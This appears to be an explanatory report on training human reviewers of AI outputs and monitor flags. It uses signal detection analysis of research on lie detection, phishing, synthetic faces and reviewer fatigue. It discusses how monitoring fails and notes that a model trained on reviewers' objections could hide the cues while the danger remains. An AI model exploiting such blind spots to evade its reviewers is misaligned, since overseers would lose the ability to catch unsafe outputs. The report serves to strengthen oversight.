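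Reviewers can even be taught cues that indicate the opposite of what they are told. In the first of the sham-training experiments on lie detection, Levine and his colleagues taught people four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. When the researchers later coded their own tapes, three of the four cues were significantly related to honesty. The tapes showed only two speakers, and the differences between them were mostly much larger than those between lies and truths.

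If most of a team's unsafe answers came from one AI model and most of its safe answers from another, a cue such as long bullet lists might only indicate which model wrote the answer. The team could check for this by counting how often each cue appears in each model's safe and unsafe answers.

People who judge flags need cue counts from flagged cases. Suppose a monitor flags exactly those conversations that mention a gun. The mention may well be a valid cue among all conversations, but it can't help a reviewer distinguish correct flags from false alarms, because every flagged conversation contains it.

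The counts also have to be large enough. If a cue occurs in 30 of 50 unsafe cases and 20 of 50 safe ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39, so the cue could be fairly useful or almost worthless.

The lesson includes the cues that pass these tests, along with safe cases that have each cue and unsafe cases that lack it. These counterexamples teach reviewers that a cue changes the odds that a case is unsafe but doesn't settle the question. The team needs to repeat the counts from time to time and drop cues that no longer pass.

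### A cue in 60% of unsafe cases and 40% of safe ones

Suppose that 60% of unsafe health answers and 40% of safe ones cite no source. A missing source is then an informative cue, because it is 1.5 times as common in unsafe answers as in safe ones. But if 1% of all answers are unsafe, 10,000 answers would include 60 unsafe and 3,960 safe ones without a source. An answer without a source would have a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, compared with 1% for answers in general.

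Suppose the hypothetical reviewer from the calculations, who catches 60% of unsafe cases and rejects 10% of safe ones, learns that a missing source is a warning sign. She still rejects everything she rejected before, and now also rejects every answer without a source. For simplicity, assume that the cue is unrelated to whatever she already noticed, both among the safe answers and among the unsafe ones.

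The reviewer used to miss 40% of the unsafe answers. Because 60% of those missed answers have the cue, she now catches another 24% of the unsafe answers, for a total of 84%. She also wrongly rejects another 36% of the safe answers, because the cue appears in 40% of the 90% she used to accept.

| What she does with the cue | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
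| Objects whenever she sees it | 84% | 46% | 1.09 |
| Gives it the best weight, keeping false alarms at 10% | 62% | 10% | 1.59 |

Her misses fall from 40% to 16%, but her discrimination gets worse because she lets a weak cue override better evidence. At 1% prevalence, each extra catch comes with about 149 more false alarms, twice as many as with Course A, which only made her readier to object.

The last row shows the most she could gain from this cue, which is two percentage points in her hit rate. To get that, she would have to require slightly less other evidence to object when the source was missing and slightly more when it was present. Few people could weigh a cue that precisely, and a lesson that presents it as a warning sign encourages them to give it too much weight.

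A cue that is just as common in unsafe answers but much rarer in safe ones would be far more useful. Suppose 60% of unsafe answers but only 2% of safe ones give an exact dose without asking about other medicines. If she objected to every answer with this cue, she would again catch 84% of the unsafe answers but reject only about 12% of the safe ones. Her d′ would rise to 2.18, and she would raise about seven more false alarms for each additional unsafe answer she caught.

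### Phishing cues in ordinary email

Phishing emails imitate genuine messages to trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away information. Safety lessons commonly warn about the same few signs. A recent set of test emails makes it possible to check how well those signs distinguish phishing from genuine emails.

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help write workplace emails for a fictitious company. They made the phishing and legitimate emails in pairs on the same subject, such as a payroll change, and recorded six cues in each. They analysed 69 phishing emails and 77 legitimate ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

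| Cue | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails | How many times as common in phishing | Chance of phishing if 1% of emails are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 62% | 10% | 6.0 | 5.7% |
| Request for personal information | 32% | 6% | 4.9 | 4.7% |
| External sender | 74% | 18% | 4.1 | 3.9% |
| Generic greeting | 61% | 45% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Link | 67% | 52% | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Attachment | 28% | 25% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

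A generic greeting is close to the invented cue with rates of 60% and 40%. Someone who treated it as a warning sign would suspect nearly half of the legitimate emails. Urgent language is a much better cue, but at 1% prevalence about 17 in 18 urgent emails would still be legitimate.

Combinations of cues are more informative. If urgent language and an external sender occurred independently among phishing emails and among legitimate ones, seeing both would multiply the odds of phishing by about 24 and raise the chance from 1% to about 20%. But the cues may well overlap. If urgent emails mostly came from outside the company, the second cue would add little, and a reviewer who gave both full weight would count the same evidence twice.

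These frequencies come from a test set and may not match real company mail. The "legitimate" emails are also synthetic, and Winokur and colleagues gave some of them suspicious features so that the task wouldn't be too easy. A company that wanted to teach these cues would need to count how often they appear in its own mail.

Thirty people took a short interactive lesson on nine signs of phishing, with an example of each, followed by a seven-question quiz. They then judged the emails without feedback. They missed 25.3% of the phishing emails and wrongly suspected 11.2% of the legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.3. Everyone had the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The researchers also removed 23 confusing emails from the results, which might have lowered both error rates.

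The same cues that helped people catch phishing also led them to suspect legitimate emails. Each additional cue raised the odds of a correct answer by about 46% for phishing emails and reduced them by about 32% for legitimate ones.

This analysis gave attachments and urgent language equal weight, although the table suggests that an attachment is barely a cue. A lesson could do better by ranking the cues and pairing each phishing example with a legitimate email that shares its most striking feature, such as a genuine notice about a deadline. It could also put more emphasis on signs that Winokur and colleagues taught but didn't count, such as a link that doesn't match the sender. Those signs may be rarer in legitimate email, but someone would need to check.

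### Learning to spot synthetic faces

Experiments with computer-generated faces compare trained people with untrained ones. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, tested 184 people online. Each person judged 32 faces, half of them synthetic, and saw each for up to 15 seconds. After the first 16 faces, 95 randomly assigned people received training, while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break.

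The lesson taught people to examine a face in five parts, starting with the ears and eyes. It also described flaws that synthetic images may contain, such as unnaturally smooth or irregular skin, asymmetrical faces, glasses that blend into the skin and strange objects in the background. People saw images with these flaws marked and explained.

Trained people then judged 71.1% of the faces correctly, compared with 68.3% for those who had the break. The difference of 2.79 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Two much larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall score.

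| | Synthetic faces called real, before and after | Real faces called synthetic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 43%, then 21% | 22%, then 37% |
| Break | 42%, then 42% | 21%, then 22% |

Training halved the misses and raised false alarms by about 15 percentage points. Calculated from these group averages, d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15 in the trained group and hardly changed in the group that took a break. The trained group's criterion fell from about 0.30 to −0.24. Training may have made people slightly better at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but the larger and clearer change was that they called more faces synthetic. If only 1% of faces were synthetic, the trained group would raise about 72 more false alarms than the other group for each additional synthetic face it caught.

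The choice of cues may explain much of this. Real faces are often uneven, and photographs can make real skin look smooth. Rehman and colleagues collected the flaws from earlier research and don't report how often each one occurs in real faces. They took the order of the facial regions from a course on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Ears may be excellent for comparing faces without being the best place to look for signs of a synthetic image.

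Nearly all the improvement was on faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. These were half the synthetic faces, and the trained group's hit rate on them rose from 25% to 63%. The other half came from a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, and people already caught 89% of those before training. Each half of the test had only four faces of each type, so the result could depend heavily on a few pictures.

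Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They tested super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, alongside people with ordinary ability. The five-minute lesson showed six synthetic faces with specific flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. People then judged ten practice faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flawed examples again.

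The trained and untrained groups were different people, 270 in total, excluding another control group that had no trained counterpart. The main article reports hit rates, d′ and c, but the false-alarm rates are in a supplement. The false-alarm rates below are estimated from the average d′ and c. Hit rates estimated the same way are within about three percentage points of the published ones, so the estimates are rough but usable.

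| Group | Synthetic faces called real | Real faces called synthetic (estimated) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 59% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 36% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 69% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 49% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Trained super-recognisers missed far fewer synthetic faces than untrained super-recognisers, with about the same rate of false alarms. Among people with ordinary ability, the trained group's miss rate was 20 percentage points lower and its false alarm rate perhaps 5 points higher. The untrained group with ordinary ability had a negative d′, which means they found the synthetic faces more convincing than the real ones. Training raised performance only to chance, so these people's judgements would still be no use for screening photographs.

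A second experiment suggests that training did more than make people readier to call faces synthetic. Gray and colleagues showed new groups pairs of one real and one synthetic face and asked which was synthetic. Being readier to call faces synthetic doesn't help in that task. Trained super-recognisers chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Among people with ordinary ability, the trained group scored 48% and the untrained group 42%.

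The two lessons may have had different effects because Gray and colleagues taught more specific flaws and let people practise on real as well as synthetic faces. A middle tooth, for example, is probably much rarer in real photographs than an uneven face. But the experiments also used different people and images, and only one lesson included feedback, so we can't tell from them why the effects differed.

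Neither experiment had a sham-training group, so some of the change could have come from taking any lesson at all. In the single-face test by Gray and colleagues, trained people spent almost twice as long on each face as untrained people. Among trained people with ordinary ability, those who took longer tended to do better. Telling people to slow down might therefore have produced part of the gain without teaching them any cues.

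Both teams tested people in the same session as the lesson, but Gray and colleagues cite work by Seabrooke and co-workers in which the benefit of training on synthetic faces lasted at least 20 days.

### Lie-detection training improves the detection of lies, not truths

Lie detection has the largest body of training research, and untrained people lean towards believing what they are told. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) used results from 24,483 people and found that people without special training correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If a lie is treated as the unsafe case, the miss rate is 53% and the false-alarm rate is 39%.

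Levine summarises three meta-analyses, all of which found that training improved overall accuracy. In James Driskell's 2012 review, the gain was 0.50 standard deviations. Levine doesn't report that review's results for lies and truths separately.

Levine gives separate accuracy figures for lies and truths, which appear to come from a 2003 review by Mark Frank and Thomas Feeley. Training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55%, but accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. Levine thinks the evidence suggests that training mostly makes people more cynical.

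In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) found that training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies where accuracy on lies and truths could be separated, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by only 0.06.

Both reviews are consistent with training slightly improving people's ability to tell lies from truths, as well as making them readier to call a statement a lie. If only their threshold had changed, the rise in hits from 49% to 55% in the 2003 figures should have come with a rise in false alarms from 42% to about 48%, but false alarms rose only to 44%. Hauch and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on truths.

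The content of the training may explain little of even that improvement. In the only sham-training experiment where teaching valid cues helped, accuracy was 50% without training, 56% with sham training and 58% with real training. Both kinds of training raised the share of statements that people called lies.

The effect of training also depended on which cues it taught. Hauch and colleagues report that when studies taught people cues to honesty, only accuracy on truths improved. Reviewers of AI outputs might similarly raise fewer false alarms if they learned what safe outputs look like as well as unsafe ones. A course that taught both would still need to be tested for both misses and false alarms, because learning one set of cues might undo the effect of learning the other.

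Hauch and colleagues found larger effects for training on what people said than for training on gestures or tone of voice. In *Teaching professionals to detect deception* (2012), 99 professionals at a secure forensic hospital improved from 61% to 70% accuracy on written transcripts after a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on analysing the content of statements. But the study compared the same people before and after, and it did not separate accuracy on lies from accuracy on truths.

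Levine also describes a trial at international airports in which security agents had two weeks of training. Agents who learned to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the people posing as passengers with a false story, while those who learned to question passengers actively about the content of their answers caught about two-thirds. Levine gives no false-alarm rates, but the gap fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that getting better evidence helps more than reading weak cues.

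### Retiring cues that have expired

A cue can stop working when the things people are trying to catch change. Winokur and colleagues taught people that grammatical errors are a sign of phishing, but their emails contained few such errors because they wanted to imitate more plausible attacks. Gray and colleagues expect the flaws in synthetic faces to become less obvious as the generators improve. They cite research on morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces. In one study, training people to look for visible flaws such as blurred hair helped them detect the morphs. In another, the researchers removed those flaws and trained people to look for subtler ones, and the training had no effect.

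Teaching reviewers to look for certain cues can help make those cues obsolete. Rehman and colleagues note that developers could use the flaws the researchers taught people to spot to improve face generators. Similarly, if developers trained a language model to avoid whatever reviewers object to, the cues might disappear from its outputs while the danger remained.

An expired cue can cause misses as well as false alarms, because reviewers also treat its absence as a sign of safety. The strong cue about doses, for example, appeared in 60% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones, so an answer without it was less than half as likely to be unsafe as an average answer. If a new version of the model shows the cue in only 5% of its unsafe answers, the cue's absence is almost no evidence of safety, but a reviewer who learned the old lesson may still relax when she doesn't see it.

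Teams should recheck their cues on new labelled cases whenever the model changes, and at regular intervals in between. The people who label those cases shouldn't use the cue to decide what is unsafe, or it will seem valid long after it has stopped working. When a cue fails, teams should tell reviewers to stop using it, because dropping it from the next course won't reach people who have already been trained.

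### How far this applies to AI outputs

A limited search found no experiment that trained people on cues to unsafe language-model outputs or agent actions and reported both miss and false-alarm rates, though one may exist. The case for this training therefore rests on evidence from other tasks, some of which transfers better than the rest.

In any task, a cue that is nearly as common in safe cases as in unsafe ones can't do much to help people tell them apart, whether the case is an email or an agent's command. Teaching cues probably also risks making reviewers readier to object, since this happened with both faces and lies. The size of that effect in reviewers is unknown. People in the face experiments looked at pictures for seconds, whereas a reviewer may read a long log and be able to check what it contains.

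Phishing detection is probably the closest of the three tasks to reviewing AI outputs and flags, because people read text, look for particular features and can compare details such as a sender and a link. But NEST-Phish has no untrained group, so of the three tasks, phishing provides the least evidence here about whether training works.

Teaching cues may work better for insecure code than for lie detection, because in code the cue can be nearly the same thing as the fault. A reviewer who learns to trace where a visitor's text goes in a web page should catch more missing safeguards without rejecting much sound code. That lesson won't help with a different fault, such as a billing program that ignores refunds.

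Lie detection could be a better guide for conversations that may precede violence, where the first problem is that there are few known cases. If three of five known attackers had used a certain phrase, the 95% interval for the share of attackers who use it would be about 23% to 88%. With a range that wide, nobody could choose a sensible weight for the phrase, no matter how many harmless conversations they checked for it.

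Where reviewers can run a check, teaching them to run it may help more than any list of warning signs. For example, testing the billing program from the coding study with a refund creates a clear difference between sound and faulty code. Hartwig and Bond similarly recommend creating clear differences between liars and truth-tellers. Reviewers would still have to learn when to use such a test and what result to expect.

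## Training by practice, feedback and warnings

A list of cues helps only if somebody knows which cues are informative and keeps the list up to date. Without such a list, reviewers can still practise on cases with known answers, take a short lesson on how to check a doubtful case, or read a warning that the AI makes mistakes. These methods work differently, so they should differ in their effects on discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c).

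### Practice with feedback

In feedback training, a reviewer judges cases one at a time and learns the right answer after each. After enough cases, she may recognise unsafe ones by features that nobody has listed and that she couldn't name herself, which would raise d′. She also learns from the answers how often cases are unsafe, which moves c. Practice can easily move c without raising d′.

Practice does seem to improve discrimination in airport X-ray screening. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), Jason McCarley and colleagues had people search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. They became faster and better at telling bags with knives from bags without them. Eye tracking showed that the improvement came from recognising a knife once they looked at it, not from searching the bag more effectively. Their performance got worse when the researchers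 introduced unfamiliar knives.

The participants weren't professional screeners, and people can learn to recognise the shapes of knives, while an unsafe command may have no typical look. But people reviewing AI outputs probably have the same difficulty with new dangers that the participants had with new knives. Reviewers who practise only on commands that erase databases may get no better at spotting commands that leak passwords, so a practice set needs many different examples of each kind of danger.

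### The mix of cases in practice

In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) tested how the share of phishing emails in practice affects what people learn. Their 593 participants judged emails before, during and after a 40-email practice session. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the practice emails were phishing.

The share of phishing emails in practice clearly affected the criterion. People who practised with 25% phishing became slightly more reluctant to call an email phishing. Those who practised with 50% became more willing to do so, and those with 75% became even more willing. The change in d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. People in the 50% and 75% groups also became more overconfident, while people in the 25% group became less overconfident.

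The result for d′ is weaker than the result for c. According to *Toward Personalized Adaptive Anti Phishing Training and Automated Assistants*, each test had ten emails, of which about two were phishing, which is too few to measure one person's hit rate precisely. Judging by the published spread of scores, the margin of error for a difference in d′ between two groups is about ±0.4, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Because everyone practised, the experiment compares different mixes but doesn't show how much practice itself helped.

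The formula for the best criterion shows why the mix of safe and unsafe cases in practice matters. The table assumes that the invented reviewer, who has a d′ of 1.53, treats both errors as equally bad and that practice moves her to exactly the criterion that suits the practice mix. The last column applies the resulting false-alarm rate to 10,000 live cases, 1% of them unsafe.

| Unsafe share in practice | c | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases rejected | False alarms in live work |
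|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72 | 52% | 7% | about 680 |
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% | about 2,200 |
| 75% | −0.72 | 93% | 48% | about 4,800 |

Her discrimination is the same in every row, so the 75% mix reduces her misses only by making her readier to object.

A team could use this effect deliberately. If 1% of cases are unsafe and a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, a reviewer should object when her impression of a case would be at least half as likely if the case were unsafe as if it were safe. That rule is also best for practice in which two-thirds of the cases are unsafe and both errors count equally. If a miss is only as bad as 20 false alarms, the matching practice mix has about 17% unsafe cases. Reviewers could therefore learn on any mix that supplies enough examples, then finish with a block of cases in the matching mix. The experiments didn't test this, and the effect would probably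 fade as reviewers went back to work where unsafe cases are rare.

Singh and colleagues also compared people who earned a point for each correct answer with people who earned the same but lost a point for each wrong one. The penalty made no significant difference to d′ or c. Signal detection theory predicts the result for c, because the penalty was the same for misses and false alarms and so gave people no new reason to avoid one more than the other. A larger penalty for misses than for false alarms should lower the criterion. But in an experiment by Jensen and co-workers, which the paper cites, punishment reduced motivation and hits, even when combined with rewards.

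Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that detailed feedback helped people more than feedback that gave only the outcome. For a reviewer of agent actions, "unsafe, because this command also deletes the backup" is more useful than "wrong".

### Phishing exercises at work

Many companies use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. This exercise gives feedback only after a miss. Employees get none when they delete a genuine message, so the exercise may teach them to be suspicious without teaching them to tell phishing from genuine email.

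Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, combined results from earlier experiments and concluded that training significantly improves phishing detection. However, 45 of the 82 studies they reviewed reported too little data for them to calculate an effect size.

Large trials in ordinary work have been less encouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of five groups and used ten simulated phishing emails. Control-group employees who clicked the link saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a static page or an interactive exercise, which gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked.

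Training reduced the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email made a much bigger difference, since some emails drew clicks from 1% or 2% of people and others from 30% or more. A company without a control group could easily credit training for a drop in clicks that came from sending an easier email. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed their annual security course and whether they clicked.

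Most employees got very little training from the phishing exercises. Only those who failed saw a lesson, about 10% in a typical month, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they had chosen to finish and may have been more careful to begin with.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested which part of embedded training works. They sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Of the employees who entered their login details on the fake site, some saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no follow-up. The table covers people in these groups who fell for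 at least one email.

| What followed a failure | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The page and the warning email both did significantly better than nothing, but did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the employees interviewed had not gone through the training page, often for lack of time. Some who had read it said they already knew its content. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the lesson.

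That seems plausible, but the last column amounts to ten people in the control group, one in the training group and two in the warning group. The trial didn't test a reminder on its own, because every reminder came with a lesson or a threat. It also provides little evidence of how much the lesson would help people who actually read it. The company did make people who failed twice take the training, with no significant improvement, but that group was small.

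Neither trial shows whether training made people reject more genuine email. Ho and colleagues defined failure as clicking a simulated phishing link, which measures only misses. Lain and colleagues had data on every email employees reported, including the company filter's verdict, so they could have estimated how many reports were mistaken. They say rewards for reporting did not seem to make people more accurate, but they compare trained and untrained employees by clicks and entered login details. A reminder could have made people read more carefully, which would raise d′, or distrust email in general, which would lower c.

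Another trial, with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, found no significant effect of training on clicks or reports. Together, these results give little support for brief lessons that people can close. They are less relevant to paid reviewers, who judge cases as their main task and can be given time to practise.

### Misinformation games

Research on misinformation shows how counting only one type of error can mislead. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn common manipulation tricks by pretending to spread false stories. Earlier studies found that people rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

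Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They drew ROC curves from reliability ratings of true and fake items, as a test builder can do with confidence ratings. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination but made players more likely to call items false, including true ones.

Later work is more favourable to this kind of training. Leder and colleagues (2024) reported that adding exercises with feedback to such a game improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable content. Simchon and colleagues (2025) used signal detection theory to combine 33 experiments with about 37,000 people, and found that "inoculation", the general name for training people against manipulation, improved discrimination without making participants more distrustful overall.

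Both findings may be right, because the combined analysis covers more than the two games. The feedback result is the most useful for a team that trains reviewers. A lesson about tricks gives people a reason to be suspicious, but feedback on both true and false items can show them when their suspicion is wrong.

### Short lessons on how to check

A lesson on checking teaches reviewers to get more evidence, for example by running the code or looking up a cited source. It should raise d′ if these checks give different results for safe and unsafe cases. It doesn't have to change c, although a lesson full of alarming examples probably would.

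Suppose the invented reviewer learns a check that rejects 90% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones. She uses it only on cases she rated "probably safe" or "probably unsafe" in the earlier table, and objects to those it rejects. She still objects to the 39 unsafe and 2 safe cases she was sure were unsafe. The check catches another 35 unsafe cases and wrongly rejects one or two safe ones. Her hit rate rises from 60% to about 74%, her false-alarm rate falls from 10% to about 3%, and her d′ rises from 1.53 to about 2.5.

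In live work at 1% prevalence, that would take about 2,800 checks for every 10,000 cases. She would still miss the 22% of unsafe cases that she was sure were safe, because she would never check them. Checking all 10,000 cases would catch most of those.

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson that told people to reason for themselves before relying on AI and to confirm important information through a separate source. Aydin randomly assigned 151 people to this lesson or to one of equal length on conventional computer security, such as passwords and backups. Everyone then answered the same 18 questions. The group that learned to verify scored 65.3% and the other group 57.4%, a statistically significant difference.

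The control group also had a lesson, so taking a lesson can't by itself explain the difference. But the test suited the "verify" lesson, because the best answer in all three email scenarios was to contact the supposed sender through official channels. A person who verified everything would have got full marks on them, and no scenario measured the burden of needless checks. On the eight "awareness" questions, where people judged short factual claims, the groups scored 62.0% and 57.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

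Aydin reports the share of correct answers but doesn't calculate separate miss and false-alarm rates, so the effects on d′ and c are unknown. People took the test straight after the lesson and said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work weeks later.

Telling people to verify is also not enough if they don't know how. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people did some checking, but much of it couldn't have exposed the error. A useful lesson would teach a specific check, what safe and unsafe results look like, and which cases are worth checking.

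### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

A warning makes the reviewer expect more AI errors but contains no information about any particular case, so she should object on weaker evidence, which lowers c. It can also raise d′ if it makes her check AI answers she had been accepting without looking.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split. The last column below shows how often people rejected correct advice on samples with the opposite split, which were about equally hard. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two published subgroups.

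| Experiment | What people were told | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No error information | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No error information | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | No error information | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, people who were warned accepted less wrong advice and rejected hardly any more correct advice. If the warnings had only lowered people's criterion for objecting, false alarms would normally have increased more than this, so the warnings probably improved discrimination as well. The task was easy enough to allow that. In the third experiment, people without AI advice got only 4% of the critical samples wrong, so anyone who looked properly could usually see the answer. A reviewer who doubts an answer about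 contract law can't check it just by looking again, and the same warning might only make her object more often.

The effect was also unreliable. Telling people that the AI was "20% wrong" appeared to work better than telling them it was "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. The third experiment repeated the second and found no significant benefit while the AI was giving advice.

Some people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had not been warned misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this after-effect, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant at this stage, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

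Vicente and Matute did not calculate d′ or c, and they did not test a warning about an AI that is nearly always right. Their simulated AI was wrong on one sample in six. With a much more accurate tool, most of the objections that a warning prompts could be false alarms. They cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. A warning should therefore give the tool's actual error rate on the kind of case under review, and the team should update the warning when the rate changes.

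### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether a reviewer's misses come from poor discrimination or a strict criterion. A team can find out by calculating the optimal criterion from the prevalence and how serious misses and false alarms are, then comparing it with the reviewer's c from the baseline.

If a reviewer's c is higher than the value that minimizes the expected harm from misses and false alarms, she is too reluctant to object. The team should tell her how often cases are unsafe and how much harm a miss does, then give her practice with a mix of safe and unsafe cases suited to that harm. In one phishing experiment, people who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. This is only a correlation, but explaining the consequences takes little effort. If she works with AI advice and rarely questions it, an accurate warning about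 its errors is also worth trying.

If a reviewer's c is already at or below the value that minimizes the total harm from misses and false alarms, making her more suspicious would do more harm than good. Her misses then come from poor discrimination. If she misreads evidence that is in front of her, practice with feedback is the better choice. If she could find the answer by running a test or consulting a source, a lesson on checking is better. Training can't help if the evidence is neither in the case nor available through a check.

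In live work where 1% of cases are unsafe, the invented reviewer's criterion before training is too strict if a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms. Moving to the criterion that minimizes the total harm from misses and false alarms would raise her catches from 60 to 89 of every 100 unsafe cases, but add about 2,800 false alarms per 10,000 cases. If a miss is only as bad as 20 false alarms, she already objects too readily, and the only worthwhile way to reduce her misses is to improve her discrimination between safe and unsafe cases.

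## Deciding how many flags reviewers receive

Training can make reviewers more accurate, but the monitor's threshold determines how many flags they receive. Lowering the threshold means fewer unsafe outputs get past the monitor, but reviewers receive more false flags. If the extra flags make reviewers worse at recognizing unsafe outputs, the team may catch fewer of them than it did with the higher threshold.

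### How the monitor's errors combine with the reviewer's

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe. A monitor flags 90% of the unsafe outputs and 2% of the safe ones, which gives 90 true flags and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.3% of the flags are true. A reviewer reads every flagged output, catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. Together, the monitor and the reviewer catch 72 of the 100 unsafe outputs and wrongly reject about 200 safe ones.

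Nobody stops an output unless the monitor flags it and the reviewer then objects, so the rates multiply:

combined hit rate = monitor's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate

combined false-alarm rate = monitor's false-alarm rate × reviewer's false-alarm rate

Here the combined hit rate is 72% and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.2%. Reviewing the flags removes most of the monitor's false alarms, but it can't raise the hit rate above the monitor's 90%.

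The calculation assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make their errors independently, so that she is as good on the unsafe cases it flags as on those it misses. If her 80% came from a test on all kinds of unsafe cases, the true total could be anywhere from 70 (if she would have caught all ten cases the monitor missed) to 80 (if she would have missed all ten). Her false-alarm rate may also be higher on flagged cases, because the safe ones often resemble unsafe ones. Measuring her catch rate and false-alarm rate on flagged cases avoids both problems.

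Now suppose the team lowers the monitor's threshold, so that it flags 95% of the unsafe outputs and 5% of the safe ones.

| Monitor's threshold | Flags | True flags | Reviewer's hit rate | Unsafe outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,088 | 90 (4.3%) | 80% | 72 |
| Lower, reviewer unaffected | 5,090 | 95 (1.9%) | 80% | 76 |
| Lower, reviewer overloaded | 5,090 | 95 (1.9%) | 60% | 57 |

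At the lower threshold, the monitor flags five more unsafe outputs, but if the extra load cuts the reviewer's hit rate to 60% (an invented figure), the final number of catches falls from 72 to 57. The lower threshold increases final catches only if her hit rate stays above about 76%.

That leaves little room because the extra flags have the weakest evidence. Only five of the 3,002 extra flags are true, or about one in 600. Reading all 3,002 at two minutes each would take about 100 hours.

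### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this trade-off with a simulation that used 125 actions a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Turan labelled 83 of them as actions that should be blocked or need a person's approval. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

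The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she is 80% reliable at the 35th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
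|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's recommendation depends on the assumption about reviewer fatigue. When Turan calculated costs as if the reviewer never made mistakes, the cheapest policy was to send her almost everything.

Turan says that this is a model, not a human study. Nobody measured how fast real reviewers tire, and the finding that more review can be less safe follows from the assumed decline. The simulated reviewer never recovers after a break, and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The model shows that the best load could be below the maximum, but 64% isn't a
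 suitable target for a team.

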